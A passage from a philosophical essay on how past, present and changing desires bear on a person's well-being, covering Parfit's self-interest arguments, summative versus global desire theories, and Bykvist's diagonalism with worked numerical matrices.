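The reply also causes trouble for the self-interest theorist when we apply it to the future. Parfit takes an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Nagel describes two possible responses. If the man is convinced that his future values are worthless, he could refuse to let them influence him now. Or he could treat both sets of values as preferences about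 how to live, and keep open the route to a respectable middle age.

The Self-interest Theory requires the young man to be cautious. He must not sign a petition or join a political movement if this might seriously embarrass his conservative older self or limit his opportunities, unless an impartial calculation favours it. In that calculation he can give his predicted values less weight because he may never come to hold them, but not because he now thinks them contemptible. Parfit thinks it clearly irrational, and perhaps even logically impossible, for the young man to give the same weight to what he thinks justified and what he thinks worthless, as this requires.

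He supports this with a comparison to belief. Someone can sensibly say that a claim is true although she used to doubt it or may one day stop believing it, but not that it is true although she doesn't believe it now. If values can be better or worse justified, as beliefs can, a person has to give a special place to the values she now thinks are better justified.

The self-interest theorist cannot appeal to a change of mind for past desires alone. She wanted to say that people can ignore past desires that depended on values they now reject. But the young man also rejects the values on which his later desires will depend. If that is a good enough reason to ignore desires, he can ignore some of his future desires, which the Self-interest Theory forbids.

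The self-interest theorist might answer that this part of Parfit's argument concerns only what it is rational to do given one's beliefs, which Parfit himself distinguishes from what one has most reason to do. If someone has poisoned your wine and you can't know it, it is rational for you to drink it, although you have most reason not to. Perhaps signing the petition is likewise rational for the young man but still a mistake. The comparison doesn't seem to work, however, because the drinker lacks a fact that would change his mind at once. The young man already knows that he will want security at forty-five, and he thinks this gives him no reason to protect it. To show that he is making a mistake, she would have to show that his future wants give him reasons whatever he thinks of them, which is the point in dispute.

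### Changes for the worse

Parfit makes an exception for changes we regard as corruption. People lose their ideals, and their judgement often declines. He remarks that many poets make worse and worse choices in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. Someone who thinks she has changed for the worse should give more weight to what she used to value.

Suppose a journalist used to refuse gifts from the companies she wrote about and now accepts them. If she thinks her old standards were naive, she can rationally ignore her earlier wish to live by them. If she thinks she has grown lazy and fond of luxury, she should give that wish some weight. But in the second case she still believes the old standards were right, even if she cares less about them. Parfit says the same about anyone who regards a change in herself as a corruption. She has reason to follow the old ideal because she still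 accepts it, so such cases don't show that past desires have weight of their own.

A person may also expect to become wiser with age, so it seems that her future values should count for more than her present ones. Parfit replies that if she can predict a particular change of mind and believes it will be an improvement, she has in effect already changed her mind.

Parfit also considers a sceptical argument for neutrality, which here means giving equal weight to all the values a person holds over her life. Since she has been wrong before and may think differently later, it may seem arrogant for her to assume that she is right now. But if this worry should make her neutral between her own values at different times, it should also make her give equal weight to the values of other people who are as likely to be right, and the self-interest theorist doesn't want neutrality between persons. Parfit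 admits that he finds this argument appealing, but also that it may be absurd to tell a person not to value more what she values more.

### The poet, whose values never changed

In the poet's case, Parfit lost his unconditional wish to write poems without coming to think poetry any less worthwhile. There is far more worth caring about than one person has time for, so our concerns can move from one thing to another without our thinking the new one is better. A self-interest theorist who wants to keep temporal neutrality must therefore say that Parfit has a strong reason to write poems now, because he wanted this most for so many years, even though he no longer has any desire to.

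Most people will probably share Parfit's reaction, but there may be several reasons for it. One is that the boy presumably hoped for a life in which poetry mattered to him, and a middle-aged man writing sonnets only to satisfy an old wish would not be living that life. If so, the man may have no good way to fulfil the old desire, and we could deny that he has a reason to write, without deciding whether past desires count. The Venice case avoids this difficulty, because a payment made without enthusiasm protects the city just as well.

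The phrase "strong reason" may also affect our judgement. It is easier to believe that the old wish gives the man a slight reason to write, perhaps enough to settle how he spends a free afternoon. But this won't help a theorist who believes in temporal neutrality, since she has to give the wish as much weight as an equally strong desire he has today.

Such complete losses of desire may also be uncommon. Rønnow-Rasmussen suggests that people who seem to change their preferences may often keep the old ones in a weaker form alongside new, stronger ones. A man who says he has given up poetry may still feel a twinge when a friend publishes a book. If so, he has a weak present desire, which everyone in this debate agrees he can take into account. Parfit stipulates that no such desire remains, but in real life it is often hard to tell whether one does.

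Many examples of lost desire involve a new desire for the opposite. Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, imagines someone who wants in 2010 to climb Mount Everest during 2012. In 2011 he loses the desire and comes to dislike the idea, and in 2012 he is made to climb it anyway. It's hard to believe this does him any good overall. But he now wants not to climb, he will probably be miserable, and somebody is forcing him, so we can't tell from this case whether the old desire counts for a little or for nothing. The poet's case is the better test, despite its other difficulties, because he has no aversion to poetry and nobody is forcing him.

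### Dorsey on unfinished projects

Not everyone thinks it is prudent to ignore past desires. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) says that when we call someone's whole life a most prudent one, we may mean that he always acted so as to best coordinate and satisfy his past, present and future desires. Bricker imagines us making this judgement after the person's death, when all his desires are past, so it would be odd to leave some out for being past. But one could include them all and still ask whether the person still had a desire when what he wanted came about.

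In *Prudence and past selves*, Dorsey (2017) defends a more limited claim. He argues that a person can benefit her past self in at least two ways, and that traditional accounts of prudence can't easily accommodate this. He thinks that for some goods it is defensible to care more about the present and future than about the past, but that prudence is neutral between past, present and future about whether a person's long-term projects succeed.

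Kauppinen (2020), in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, sets out Dorsey's reasoning. Someone who starts to knit a sweater today can't finish it today, so her success depends on what she does later. If she is prudent, she expects her later self to recognise the effort she is making now and to cooperate by finishing the sweater. By then her present self will be a past self, so she is expecting a later self to take a past self's project seriously. If she also ignores the projects of her own earlier selves, she is like someone who expects others to return her favours but doesn't return theirs. Dorsey thinks this combination of attitudes is incompatible with what she owes herself.

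By this reasoning, the man has a prudential reason to write poetry if his boyhood ambition was a project he had begun. Parfit says how long and how much the boy wanted to be a poet, but the desire alone might not amount to a project in this sense. A boy who filled notebooks and sent his work to magazines would have a stronger claim on the older man than a boy who only liked the idea of being a poet. The donor's claim is clearer, since he worked and paid for fifty years.

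Kauppinen objects that Dorsey switches between two ideas of the self. If a person's past, present and future selves are distinct, then the knitter's present self owes nothing to *herself* when she ignores an earlier self's project, because that earlier self is somebody else. If they are one person at different times, then she has the same reason to care about her past efforts as about her present ones, and there is no puzzle for Dorsey to solve. This seems a fair criticism of how Dorsey puts the argument, but it doesn't weaken his conclusion much. He could say that one person is applying a rule to her future that she refuses to apply to her past. Kauppinen himself thinks that we should care about the success of our past efforts.

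A more damaging reply is that many people don't expect so much of their later selves. Someone might start a sweater expecting to finish it if she is still interested and to give the wool away otherwise. She can consistently drop her earlier selves' projects, because she treats them as she expects her later selves to treat hers. The boy who wanted to be a poet no matter what did expect more. But Dorsey's charge concerns attitudes a person holds at one time, and at forty he need not demand the same of himself at sixty. Dorsey's argument therefore applies to people who now want their future selves to continue their projects even if they lose interest. This includes many people with serious ambitions, though perhaps not most people with hobbies.

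### Wanting something and working for it

Kauppinen himself distinguishes past desires from past efforts. He denies that satisfying a past preference is in itself a benefit, and his example, like Brandt's, is a childhood wish for a roller-coaster ride. But suppose he worked on a collection of poems and gave up trying to publish it, and a friend now persuades a major publisher to take it. Kauppinen thinks there is something to be said for this in terms of his self-interest, although he no longer has the aim.

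He explains the difference by proposing that part of a person's good lies in succeeding as an agent who pursues aims over time. What she does later can affect whether her earlier efforts achieved anything. It follows that, other things being equal, it is good for a person when her actions contribute to reaching her aims. It also follows that the more her success would depend on effort and skill rather than luck, the more she stands to gain from success and lose from failure.

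An obvious objection is that this encourages people to honour "sunk costs", meaning costs they can no longer recover, which economists warn against. Kauppinen agrees that if you have paid $120 for a concert and someone then gives you a free ticket to see a band you prefer, you should use the free ticket. But he defines a past investment as a sunk cost only if nothing you do now or later can make a noteworthy difference to its value for you. Going to the first concert would not make buying the ticket a better investment. The donor's position may be different. If a last payment would save Venice, it would make his fifty years of work a success. If the city will survive or sink whatever he does, those years are a sunk cost and he can spend the money as he likes.

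Kauppinen also thinks it matters whether the aim was worthwhile. He imagines being brought up in a cult that made him want to fill a lake with rubbish, then leaving it to develop solar cells. Nobody thinks he should go back and finish filling the lake. On his view, that is because filling it was pointless, not because the aim is in the past. He supports this by reversing the example. If he had been on the verge of a breakthrough with the solar cells when the cult converted him, he thinks it would be better for him to complete the abandoned work, unless the side effects were too bad.

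These two cases are persuasive, but they also suggest that the old desire explains little of why the solar cells are better for him. If they are better for him because they are worth more, then a man who had never wanted to make them might also do better to take them up. The convert's past efforts add something, since success would redeem them, but what they add depends on the worth of the aim. A theorist who holds that only desires determine a person's good can't adopt this explanation as it stands. Kauppinen says that one could fairly easily restate his argument in terms of a person's own values, but then the convert's present values would presumably favour the rubbish.

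When a past aim and a present one are equally worthwhile, Kauppinen gives priority to the present one by default. Completing a project one has rejected brings little joy. Also, an aim can guide a person over time only if it rules out conflicting plans until she reconsiders it. So the man who used to write poems has little reason to give up his evenings for them if he now has something equally worthwhile to do. He does have a reason to be glad if a friend publishes the old ones, and perhaps to help with the proofs.

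Dorsey and Kauppinen therefore offer more support for the donor and the author of the abandoned manuscript than for someone who merely wanted something for a long time. Neither shows that a person should give every unconditional past desire the same weight as a present one, a claim the self-interest theorist in Parfit's argument needs.

### Whether an old desire affects a person's good

Someone who finds Parfit's conclusion about the poet hard to believe can deny either that writing the poems would do the man any good or that he has a reason to pursue that good.

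We can separate these possibilities by considering what other people should do for someone whose desires have changed, since they may have reasons to benefit her whether or not she has a reason to benefit herself. Rønnow-Rasmussen raises this question for preference utilitarians, who hold that we should fulfil people's preferences as far as possible. In his example, Tom is deciding whether to sell the house he inherited from his parents, and he doesn't mind either way. His sister used to oppose a sale strongly. She has recently changed her mind and now has some interest in selling, though her old preference was stronger than her new one. If past preferences count as much as present ones, Tom ought to keep the house for her sake. Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks that most people would reject this, even leaving aside worries about paternalism and obligations. If they are right, keeping the house doesn't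 benefit her on balance, and the account of her good is mistaken as well as the account of her reasons.

He also describes a stranger choice between two worlds. In one, living people have their desires for pleasant experiences fulfilled. In the other, everyone has died, but the things they wanted still exist. If the past preferences were strong enough, a theory that counted them equally with present ones would favour the empty world.

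But Rønnow-Rasmussen finds it hard to leave past preferences out. Counting only the pleasure people feel when they know their preferences have been fulfilled would deal with Tom's sister, but it would also exclude much that people care about now. He wants his daughters to be happy whether or not he ever finds out, and on this view their happiness would matter to his good only through the pleasure it gave him. One could instead give past preferences less weight. In the Venice example, the old desires would still win at any weight above about 13 per cent, so the size of the reduction matters, and Rønnow-Rasmussen sees no principle that would justify a particular size.

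Rønnow-Rasmussen considers a rule on which past preferences count only when they don't compete with present ones. This would fit both the case of Tom's sister and the case of the friend who publishes the abandoned poems. He rejects the rule because he assumes, following the philosopher G. E. Moore, that what is valuable in itself has the same value in every situation. Somebody who doesn't share that assumption could adopt the rule, but would still need to explain why a present preference cancels the value of fulfilling a past one instead of outweighing it.

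Bykvist (1998), in *Changing preferences*, looks for a version of preference utilitarianism that fits our intuitions about people whose preferences change. He rejects the simplest way of leaving out past preferences, which is to exclude preferences because of when people have them. He argues that theories that do this lack normative appeal and can't fit into a consequentialist framework, where what we should do depends on how good the outcomes are. The birthday party illustrates why. If the man's wish for rock music counts while he has it but stops counting once it is past, the same evening with the same band would be a better outcome judged from his thirtieth year than from his fiftieth.

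If Bykvist is right, nobody can dismiss the boy's wish to be a poet just because it is old. But there could still be another reason to deny that fulfilling it would benefit the man.

The concurrence requirement could supply such a reason. It excludes the poet's wish and the donor's wishes, whether or not we call them past, because neither man still has them when they are fulfilled. It also gives self-interest theorists the explanation Parfit thought might be hard to find, since a person will still have many of her future desires when they are fulfilled.

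The concurrence requirement does not help Nagel's young man, however. At forty-five he will want security while he has it, so his later desire counts in full. A desire theorist can accept that security will benefit him then. The young man can agree and still think that the petition matters more.

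## Adding up single desires or asking about whole lives

The sums about Venice added up numbers assigned to each of the donor's desires. Parfit doubts that we can work out how good a life is this way. He calls a theory summative if it appeals to all of a person's desires about her own life and adds up their fulfilments and frustrations, with larger numbers for stronger desires. Any unit will do if we can compare the strengths of different desires.

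A global theory counts only a person's global preferences, which Parfit defines as preferences about her whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. He finds this kind of theory more plausible. If he is right, many abandoned desires would not count, since a wish to swim at moonrise or ride a roller coaster is hardly a preference about one's whole life. We would then need to consider only larger ones, such as the wish to be a poet.

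### The morning injection

Parfit's main argument against summative theories uses an imagined case in which he injects you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it would become extremely painful if you did not fulfil it within an hour. He gives you ample supplies, so this never happens. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your life goes on as before. You would have preferred not to become addicted, and you now want to be cured, but these wishes are fairly weak because the only inconvenience is carrying your supplies with you.

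Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 8, your wish not to be addicted has a strength of 3, and each counts once a day. If you were not addicted, you would have no morning desire, and your wish not to be addicted would be fulfilled.

| Daily score | Addicted | Not addicted |
|---|---|---|
| Desire for the injection | +8 | 0 |
| Wish not to be addicted | −3 | +3 |
| Summative total | +5 | +3 |
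| Global total | −3 | +3 |

On the summative theory, being addicted is better for you by 2 points a day, or 730 a year. The global theory leaves out the first row, so on that theory you are better off not being addicted. Parfit thinks this is the right answer, and that having and fulfilling this series of strong desires is in no way better for you.

The summative result depends on counting each desire once a day. Defenders of the concurrence requirement can instead multiply strength by time, as with the house by the sea. If an injection takes one minute, it is worth 8 × 1 = 8 a day. Your wish to be cured lasts all sixteen waking hours, so it counts for 3 × 960 = 2,880 against the addiction. A summative theorist who measures benefits this way can agree with Parfit. But if the wish counts only during the minute or so a day when it crosses your mind, the total favors the addiction again.

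Mariqueo-Russell proposes another way to limit the weight of passing desires without adopting a global theory. On what he calls stability-adjusted theories, a desire's average strength and its duration both affect how much its fulfilment matters. A craving that lasts half an hour would then count for little beside a wish you have had for years. To apply this to the drug, though, we have to decide whether you have a new craving each morning or a single one that keeps coming back.

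### Which preferences are global

In his guide to Parfit's appendix, published as *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Heathwood (2020) complains that the definition of a global preference is not very helpful. In the acknowledgements of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit recalls driving through France as a young man who hoped to become a philosopher. Few desires seem bigger than this, but it was not about his whole life, because it left open where he would live and whether he would have children.

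Perhaps the desire was about a part of his life considered as a whole, namely his career. But an injection is also a part of your life, and Heathwood points out that each morning you would normally want it as a whole, not element by element. The global theory would then have to count that desire, and would imply the verdict on the drug that Parfit wanted to avoid.

Parfit says the theory ignores the morning desires because you have already taken them into account in forming your global preference. Heathwood thinks this suggests a different definition, on which a desire is global if you have no conflicting desire about having it. Depending on the details, that definition may face an objection Parfit raises against ignoring desires that people would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain strongly wants to be out of that state. She would also prefer not to have this desire, because on Parfit's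 account a sensation is painful only if the person who has it doesn't want it. If we ignored her desire, we would have to say that great pain cannot be bad for her.

Perhaps a better way to develop Parfit's remark is to call a preference global if the person forms it by comparing ways her life, or a stretch of it, could go, including what she would want in each. Your wish not to be addicted could then be global, but your craving at seven in the morning would not be. Great pain would still be bad for someone who prefers a life without it. But whether a desire counted would depend on how the person came to have it. Parfit's hope of becoming a philosopher would be global if he had weighed that life against others, but not if he simply loved philosophy. A small child, or an adult who never thinks about her life in this way, would have no global preferences.

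### Whether the injections do any good

Heathwood also doubts that the drug case is possible. You strongly want each injection, you know when you are having it, and you still want it while you have it. On Parfit's own account, an experience is pleasant if you want it while you are having it. So the injections must be pleasant, although Parfit stipulates that they are not.

So Parfit can't keep both his example and his account of pleasure unless "want" has more than one meaning. Heathwood (2019) argues in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* that it does. In a behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get. In another sense, she wants only what genuinely appeals to her. He borrows an example from Warren Quinn, who imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw turned off. Heathwood thinks the man in this example turns on radios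 without enthusiasm, and that Parfit's addict is probably like him.

If so, the case is possible, but on Heathwood's view the injections do you no good, because only desires for things that genuinely appeal to us affect our well-being. With this restriction, a summative theory supports Parfit's conclusion about the drug.

If the injections do appeal to you, Heathwood thinks they benefit you, and that the word "addiction" makes this hard to see. Psychologists use the word for conditions that cause distress or harm, and this one causes neither. You don't need larger and larger doses, the drug doesn't make you ill, and you never have to worry about running out. He compares the case to a friend introducing you to a new food that you come to love and can always get.

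You still want to be rid of the addiction, whereas people who love a new food usually don't want to be rid of their liking for it. Heathwood compares you to someone whose severe religious upbringing has left her with an aversion to innocent pleasures she regularly has. It would be best for her to lose the aversion. If she can't, he thinks she does better to enjoy the pleasures and put up with the weaker frustration.

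Heathwood's two answers together deal with the drug case for a summative theory that counts only what genuinely appeals to people, but Parfit's objection still holds against a summative theory that counts every compulsion.

The restriction also has a drawback, because many preferences about whole lives are cool judgements. In another of Heathwood's examples, a smoker resists cigarettes for a month because he knows they cause cancer. Not smoking has no appeal for him, so on this theory he has a bad month, even though he does what he most wants in the behavioural sense. That verdict on the month seems right. But someone might judge just as coolly that she does not want to depend on any drug, and the theory would give her preference no weight either.

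Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, describes a more ordinary case that could replace the drug example, since it involves no compulsion and is easy to imagine. A struggling artist judges that his life goes better if he keeps painting than if he becomes an accountant, even though poverty and rejection make him miserable. He presumably also wants heating, decent meals and a buyer for his work. On a summative theory, he would be better off as an accountant if these everyday desires together outweigh his wish to paint, whereas on a global theory he would be better off painting. Many people would want him to keep painting, but they may admire him or think the choice is his without believing that painting makes him better off.

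Heathwood gives a further reason not to equate what is best for a person with what she prefers on the whole. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill only you. You divert it because you think each of them matters as much as you do. You get the outcome you most want, but surely not the one that is best for you. A summative theory can explain this, since you die before you can fulfill the desires you would have fulfilled later. A global theory seems to imply that your sacrifice is in your interest, if you prefer a short life that ends this way to a long one in which you let the others die.

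### Fifty excellent years or an endless dull life

Parfit's other argument for global theories concerns the length of a life. He imagines that he could have fifty years of extremely high quality, in which he would be very happy, achieve great things, and love and be loved by many people. Or he could have an indefinite number of years that are barely worth living. Nothing in the second life would be bad, and each day would contain a few small pleasures.

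If an excellent year is worth 100 and a dull year is worth 1, fifty excellent years are worth 5,000, and a dull life is worth more once it lasts longer than 5,000 years. Parfit doesn't believe that the dull life would be better for him, however long it lasted. He thinks he would probably globally prefer the fifty years, whichever life he led. If so, a global theory would also imply that the fifty years are better for him.

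He calls this the analogue, within one life, of what he named the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that, for any large population of people with excellent lives, there is some much larger population whose existence would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

Heathwood replies that a summative theory counts all of a person's desires about his own life, including global ones. If Parfit spent the dull life wishing he were leading the excellent one, that wish would be frustrated every year. If the frustration counts for −2 a year, each dull year is worth 1 − 2 = −1, and the life gets worse the longer it lasts. The summative theory then also implies that the fifty excellent years are better. Parfit's argument fails as he states it, because the detail he adds to support his own theory also changes what the summative theory implies. The same reply does not work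 for the drug case, because Parfit had already counted the wish not to be addicted and supposed that it was weak.

To strengthen the argument, Heathwood supposes that in the dull life Parfit would have no global desires and would take each day as it came. The summative theory then favours the dull life. But this also creates a problem for the global theory. If we judge each life by the global preferences of the person leading it, a life without such preferences can't be good for that person, even if every day is delightful.

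Parfit could answer that the preferences he would have in the excellent life also bear on how good the dull one would be. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* rejects this, arguing that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are leading it, not on how you would have felt about it had you never led it.

Heathwood then argues that the dull life really is better if it is long enough. A hundred years that are each about 95 per cent as good as the fifty excellent years would surely make a better life. Two hundred years that are each slightly less good again would be better still. If we keep doubling the length, we eventually reach a life that is barely worth living. Each life in the series is better than the one before, so if "better than" is transitive, the last must be better than the first. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, deny transitivity,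 but Heathwood finds it hard to deny.

In the population case, Parfit would reject the corresponding first step, because doubling a population adds new people without benefiting those who already exist. He can't make the same objection about a single life, since it is hard to deny that extra good years benefit the person who lives them. Heathwood suggests that our reluctance to accept the dull life comes from failures of imagination. J. M. E. McTaggart, who accepted a similar conclusion in 1927, remarked that people find it hard to imagine enormous lengths of time and care too much about the near future.

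If each step in Heathwood's argument doubles the length of the life and makes each year worth 95 per cent as much as before, it takes ninety steps for the value of a year to fall from 100 to just below 1. By then the life lasts about 6 × 10²⁸ years. A summative theorist using the same numbers would say that a dull life is better than fifty excellent years once it reaches 5,001 years. So someone could accept every step in the argument and still deny that ten thousand dull years would be better than fifty excellent ones.

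Heathwood also argues that global preferences do not solve the problem. Parfit would presumably prefer each life in the series to the one before it. If he noticed this, he would come to prefer the dull life to the fifty excellent years, and the global theory would then rank it higher too. If he still preferred the fifty years, his preferences would be circular, and a theory that counted all of them would imply that each of the two lives was better than the other. Heathwood expects that a theory requiring consistent preferences would discard the preference for the fifty years.

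It isn't obvious that this is the preference to give up. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of each of the ninety steps should be only about 40 per cent sure of all of them, if her doubts are independent. They probably aren't, because the steps are so alike, but she may still be more confident in her comparison of the first and last lives than in some step along the way. Heathwood's argument therefore gives the summative theorist a respectable defence but does not refute Parfit's view of the two lives. It does show that appealing to global preferences won't settle the matter, because the same chain of comparisons can change them.

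### When a person's view of her whole life changes

A global theory deals easily with many changed desires. The man with the birthday party has no preference about his whole life that requires rock music on one particular evening. He may well prefer a life in which he enjoys his own parties, and that favours easy listening. We don't need a separate rule about past desires to reach this result. The six-year-old's desire to ride a roller coaster doesn't count, for the same reason.

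It is less clear what the theory implies about larger ambitions. If Parfit's hope of becoming a philosopher was global, his earlier wish to be a poet presumably was too, and he lost that wish. His argument about the drug avoids this problem because your earlier and later preferences agree. Before the injection you would prefer not to become addicted, and afterwards you would prefer to be cured. Parfit says that in countless similar cases a person would have the same global preference whichever way his life went. But many people come to disagree with their younger selves about how to live.

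Plant describes such a disagreement. He argues that the global theory coincides with the view that well-being consists in life satisfaction, a person's own judgement of how her life is going overall. In one of his examples, an old man looks back on his hard-partying student days. He was happy then, his desires were fulfilled, he was very satisfied with his life, and the partying did him no later harm. Now rather puritanical, he concludes that his life was going badly and that he was seriously mistaken about it at the time. Plant says that part of the appeal of letting people decide what makes their lives good is that they can later revise their judgement of how their lives have gone. But the young man also judged his own life, and he thought it was going well.

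Suppose that the man partied from 20 to 30 and, during those years, preferred this way of living with a strength of 6. From 60 until his death at 80, he wishes with a strength of 4 that he had lived differently. A global theorist could let the old man's view settle the matter, because he has seen how the whole life turned out, while the student could only guess. But if the man had died at 59, he would never have condemned those years, and they would have been good for him. It is hard to believe that a change of mind at 60 could make his twenties bad. Parfit's version of the theory also asks what a person would prefer if he knew all the relevant facts. This removes much of the old man's advantage, and the only difference left between him and the student may be what they care about.

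The theorist could instead accept the student's view, since the student was the one at the parties. But the student's global preferences also cover his old age. If he thought a quiet, pious old age would waste his life, the theory would have to count the old man's contented evenings as bad for him. This is the same mistake as hiring the rock band, but it affects decades of his life instead of one party.

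Combining the two views seems fairer. If we multiply strength by years, the student's approval is worth 6 × 10 = 60 and the old man's regret is worth −4 × 20 = −80, so the partying years score −20. But if he had died at 70, the regret would have been worth only −40, and the same years would have scored +20. Whether his twenties were good for him would then depend on how long he lived to regret them. The theorist would also be adding up preferences again, as a summative theorist does, and would still face the original question of whether a preference keeps its weight after the person has lost it, though for fewer and larger preferences.

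One might ask the man which of his views he would want to prevail. If he says at both ages that each period should be judged by what he cared about at the time, there is no conflict to settle. But the old man in Plant's example thinks the student was wrong about the student's own life.

Counting only how a person feels about a life while leading it doesn't help either. That excludes the preferences he would have had in some other life, but the student and the old man are leading the same life.

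## Judging each period of life by the attitudes held in it

We can judge each part of the life of Plant's old man by how he feels about it while he is living through it, rather than seek one verdict on the whole. He liked his twenties when he was a student, and he likes his quiet evenings now. Bykvist defends a standard of this kind and sets out people's changing attitudes in a grid, which makes it easier to see what each theory implies.

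### Filling in the matrix

Bykvist calls the grid an attitudinal matrix. Each row stands for a time at which the person judges her life, and each column for a time that she judges. A positive number means that she favours her life at that time, a negative number that she disfavours it, and zero that she is neutral. Larger numbers stand for stronger attitudes. For Nagel's case of the adventurous youth and the quiet old age, he uses these numbers:

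| | Life in youth | Life in old age |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes held in youth | 4 | 1 |
| Attitudes held in old age | 1 | 2 |

When you are young, you favour your youth to degree 4 and the old age you expect to degree 1. When you are old, you favour your youth to degree 1 and your old age to degree 2. The example would also work with other numbers, as long as at each age you prefer the life you are then living.

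The numbers on the diagonal from the top left, here 4 and 2, stand for synchronic attitudes, which a person has toward the period she is living through. The other numbers stand for diachronic attitudes, which she has toward other periods of her life. A matrix for Plant's old man could cover ten years of parties and ten years of old age. Suppose the student favoured the parties to degree 6 and disfavoured a pious old age to degree 3, while the old man disfavours the parties to degree 4 and favours his old age to degree 5. The top row is then 6, −3 and the bottom row is −4, 5.

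Each number in the matrix stands for a person's overall attitude to everything that goes on in her life during a period. To study change on its own, Bykvist assumes that the periods are equally long and that her attitudes stay the same within each one. He also assumes that her attitudes are equally informed, rational and autonomous, that she wants things for their own sake, and that her attitudes are unconditional. This last assumption excludes wishes that apply only while they last, like the one to swim at moonrise.

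### Diagonalism

Diagonalism is Bykvist's principle that a period is good for a person to the degree that she favours it during that period, and bad for her to the degree that she disfavours it then. To compare two periods, we compare the numbers on the diagonal. In Nagel's case both periods are good for you, but youth is better, by 4 to 2. For Plant's old man, the twenties score 6 and old age scores 5. His twenties remain good for him no matter how long he lives to regret them, which was not true when we added up his approval and his regret.

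One argument for diagonalism is that a period can be good for a person only if it resonates with her while she is living it. Bykvist also uses this idea to support concurrence.

This argument seems right, but it shows only that a period can't be good for someone who doesn't favour it at the time. Diagonalists also claim that only her attitudes at the time affect how good the period is for her. One could accept the argument and still think that a year she enjoyed was somewhat better for her because she later treasured it.

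Bykvist's other argument concerns periods that a person can't grasp from other points in her life. A girl of four can have no attitude to her life as a surgeon at forty, and at forty she may remember nothing of being four. Her matrix is then blank except on the diagonal. A rule that relied on what she thinks of each period from the other could not compare the two, but diagonalism still can. Bykvist thinks this helps with transformative experiences, which nobody can understand until they have had them.

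The comparison assumes that we can tell whether the child's enthusiasm for her life was stronger than the surgeon's. Bykvist assumes that we can always compare the strengths of attitudes, and says that a more realistic model could relax this. But the ranking of the two periods depends on this assumption. In Nagel's story, we learn only that you prefer the adventurous life when young and the quiet life when old. If the old person's attachment to the quiet life had a strength of 5 instead of 2, old age would be the better period. So diagonalism gives the same answer whenever you ask, but we may have no reliable way to find out what it is.

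### When a person prefers the same period at both times

Suppose a girl of fifteen hates her boarding school and dreads adult life even more. At forty she likes her life, but she now thinks of her schooldays as the best years she ever had. One of Bykvist's schematic cases has this pattern. Her attitudes toward school and adult life are −2 and −4 at fifteen, and 4 and 2 at forty. At both ages she prefers her schooldays to her adult life, yet diagonalism implies that adult life is better for her, because she likes it while living it (2) and hated school while she was there (−2).

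Diagonalism, which judges each period of life by the attitudes held in it, can imply that one period is better for a person than another even though she prefers the other during both. Some will find this hard to accept. They may prefer a rule that Bykvist calls Pairwise Dominance, on which a period is better for her if she prefers it during both. Bykvist thinks diagonalism gets such cases right, since she dislikes the period she prefers while living it and likes the other while living that one.

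One might object that the woman would stop favouring her schooldays if she remembered how much she had hated them. Bykvist accepts this reply in some cases, but not when the attitude rests on an ideal. She might remember the misery well and still admire the hard-working, truthful girl she was. Diagonalism again ranks her adult life higher. That is plausible as a judgment of how well she was doing at fifteen, but it is less clear that her admiration should count for nothing when we ask how much those years add to her life as a whole.

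Pairwise Dominance has a worse problem, which appears when there are three periods.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes held in period 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Attitudes held in period 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Attitudes held in period 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In periods 1 and 2 the person prefers period 1 to period 2, so period 1 is better. In periods 2 and 3 she prefers period 2 to period 3, so period 2 is better. But in periods 3 and 1 she prefers period 3 to period 1, so the ranking is circular and no period is best. Following the majority of her attitudes across all three periods doesn't help, because she holds each of these preferences in two of the three. According to diagonalism, the three periods are equally good, since each scores 2.

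Bykvist also rejects a weaker rule, that one period can be better than another only if the person prefers it during at least one of the two. A man might love every part of his life equally at thirty, to degree 20, and hate every part equally at sixty, to degree −20. He never prefers either period to the other, but his thirties were surely better for him than his sixties.

### What is good, and when the benefit comes

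Theorists who accept diagonalism can still disagree about what makes a period good. Suppose the boy who wanted to be a poet does write poems at forty, perhaps because somebody pays him to, but no longer cares about poetry. Bykvist distinguishes three accounts of what might be good for him.

On the attitude version, the boy's wish is good for him because it comes true, so he benefits in boyhood, when he had the wish. On the object version, writing the poems is good for him because he wanted to write them, so he benefits at forty, when he writes them. On the satisfaction version, the combination of wanting to write and writing is good for him. When a person favours the period she is in, the combination falls within that period, but the poet's doesn't fall within either his boyhood or his forties.

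All three versions can match diagonalism if they count only synchronic attitudes, but they give different results once they count diachronic ones. The attitude version then has to add along the rows, because each attitude benefits or harms the person when they have it, while the object version has to add down the columns. Bykvist gives a counterexample to each.

| Attitudes in the earlier period; in the later period | Attitude version (rows) | Object version (columns) | Diagonalism |
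|---|---|---|---|
| −2, 2; −4, 4 | 0, then 0 | −6, then 6 | −2, then 4 |
| −2, −4; 2, 4 | −6, then 6 | 0, then 0 | −2, then 4 |

The upper line could describe someone who dislikes her youth and looks forward to better things. She likes her later life very much, but by then she loathes her youth. The attitude version implies that she was no better off later on, since her hopes cancel her early unhappiness and her loathing cancels her later happiness. The lower line could describe someone who dislikes her youth and dreads the future even more, but later favours both. The object version implies that the two periods were equally good for her. In both cases the person goes from disliking her life to liking it, and Bykvist thinks any account should recognise this as an improvement.

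He also appeals to the principle that how well off someone is at a time depends only on facts about that time. He doesn't rely on it much, because it seems to imply that knowledge of the past can't make your life better now.

### Rival views about timing

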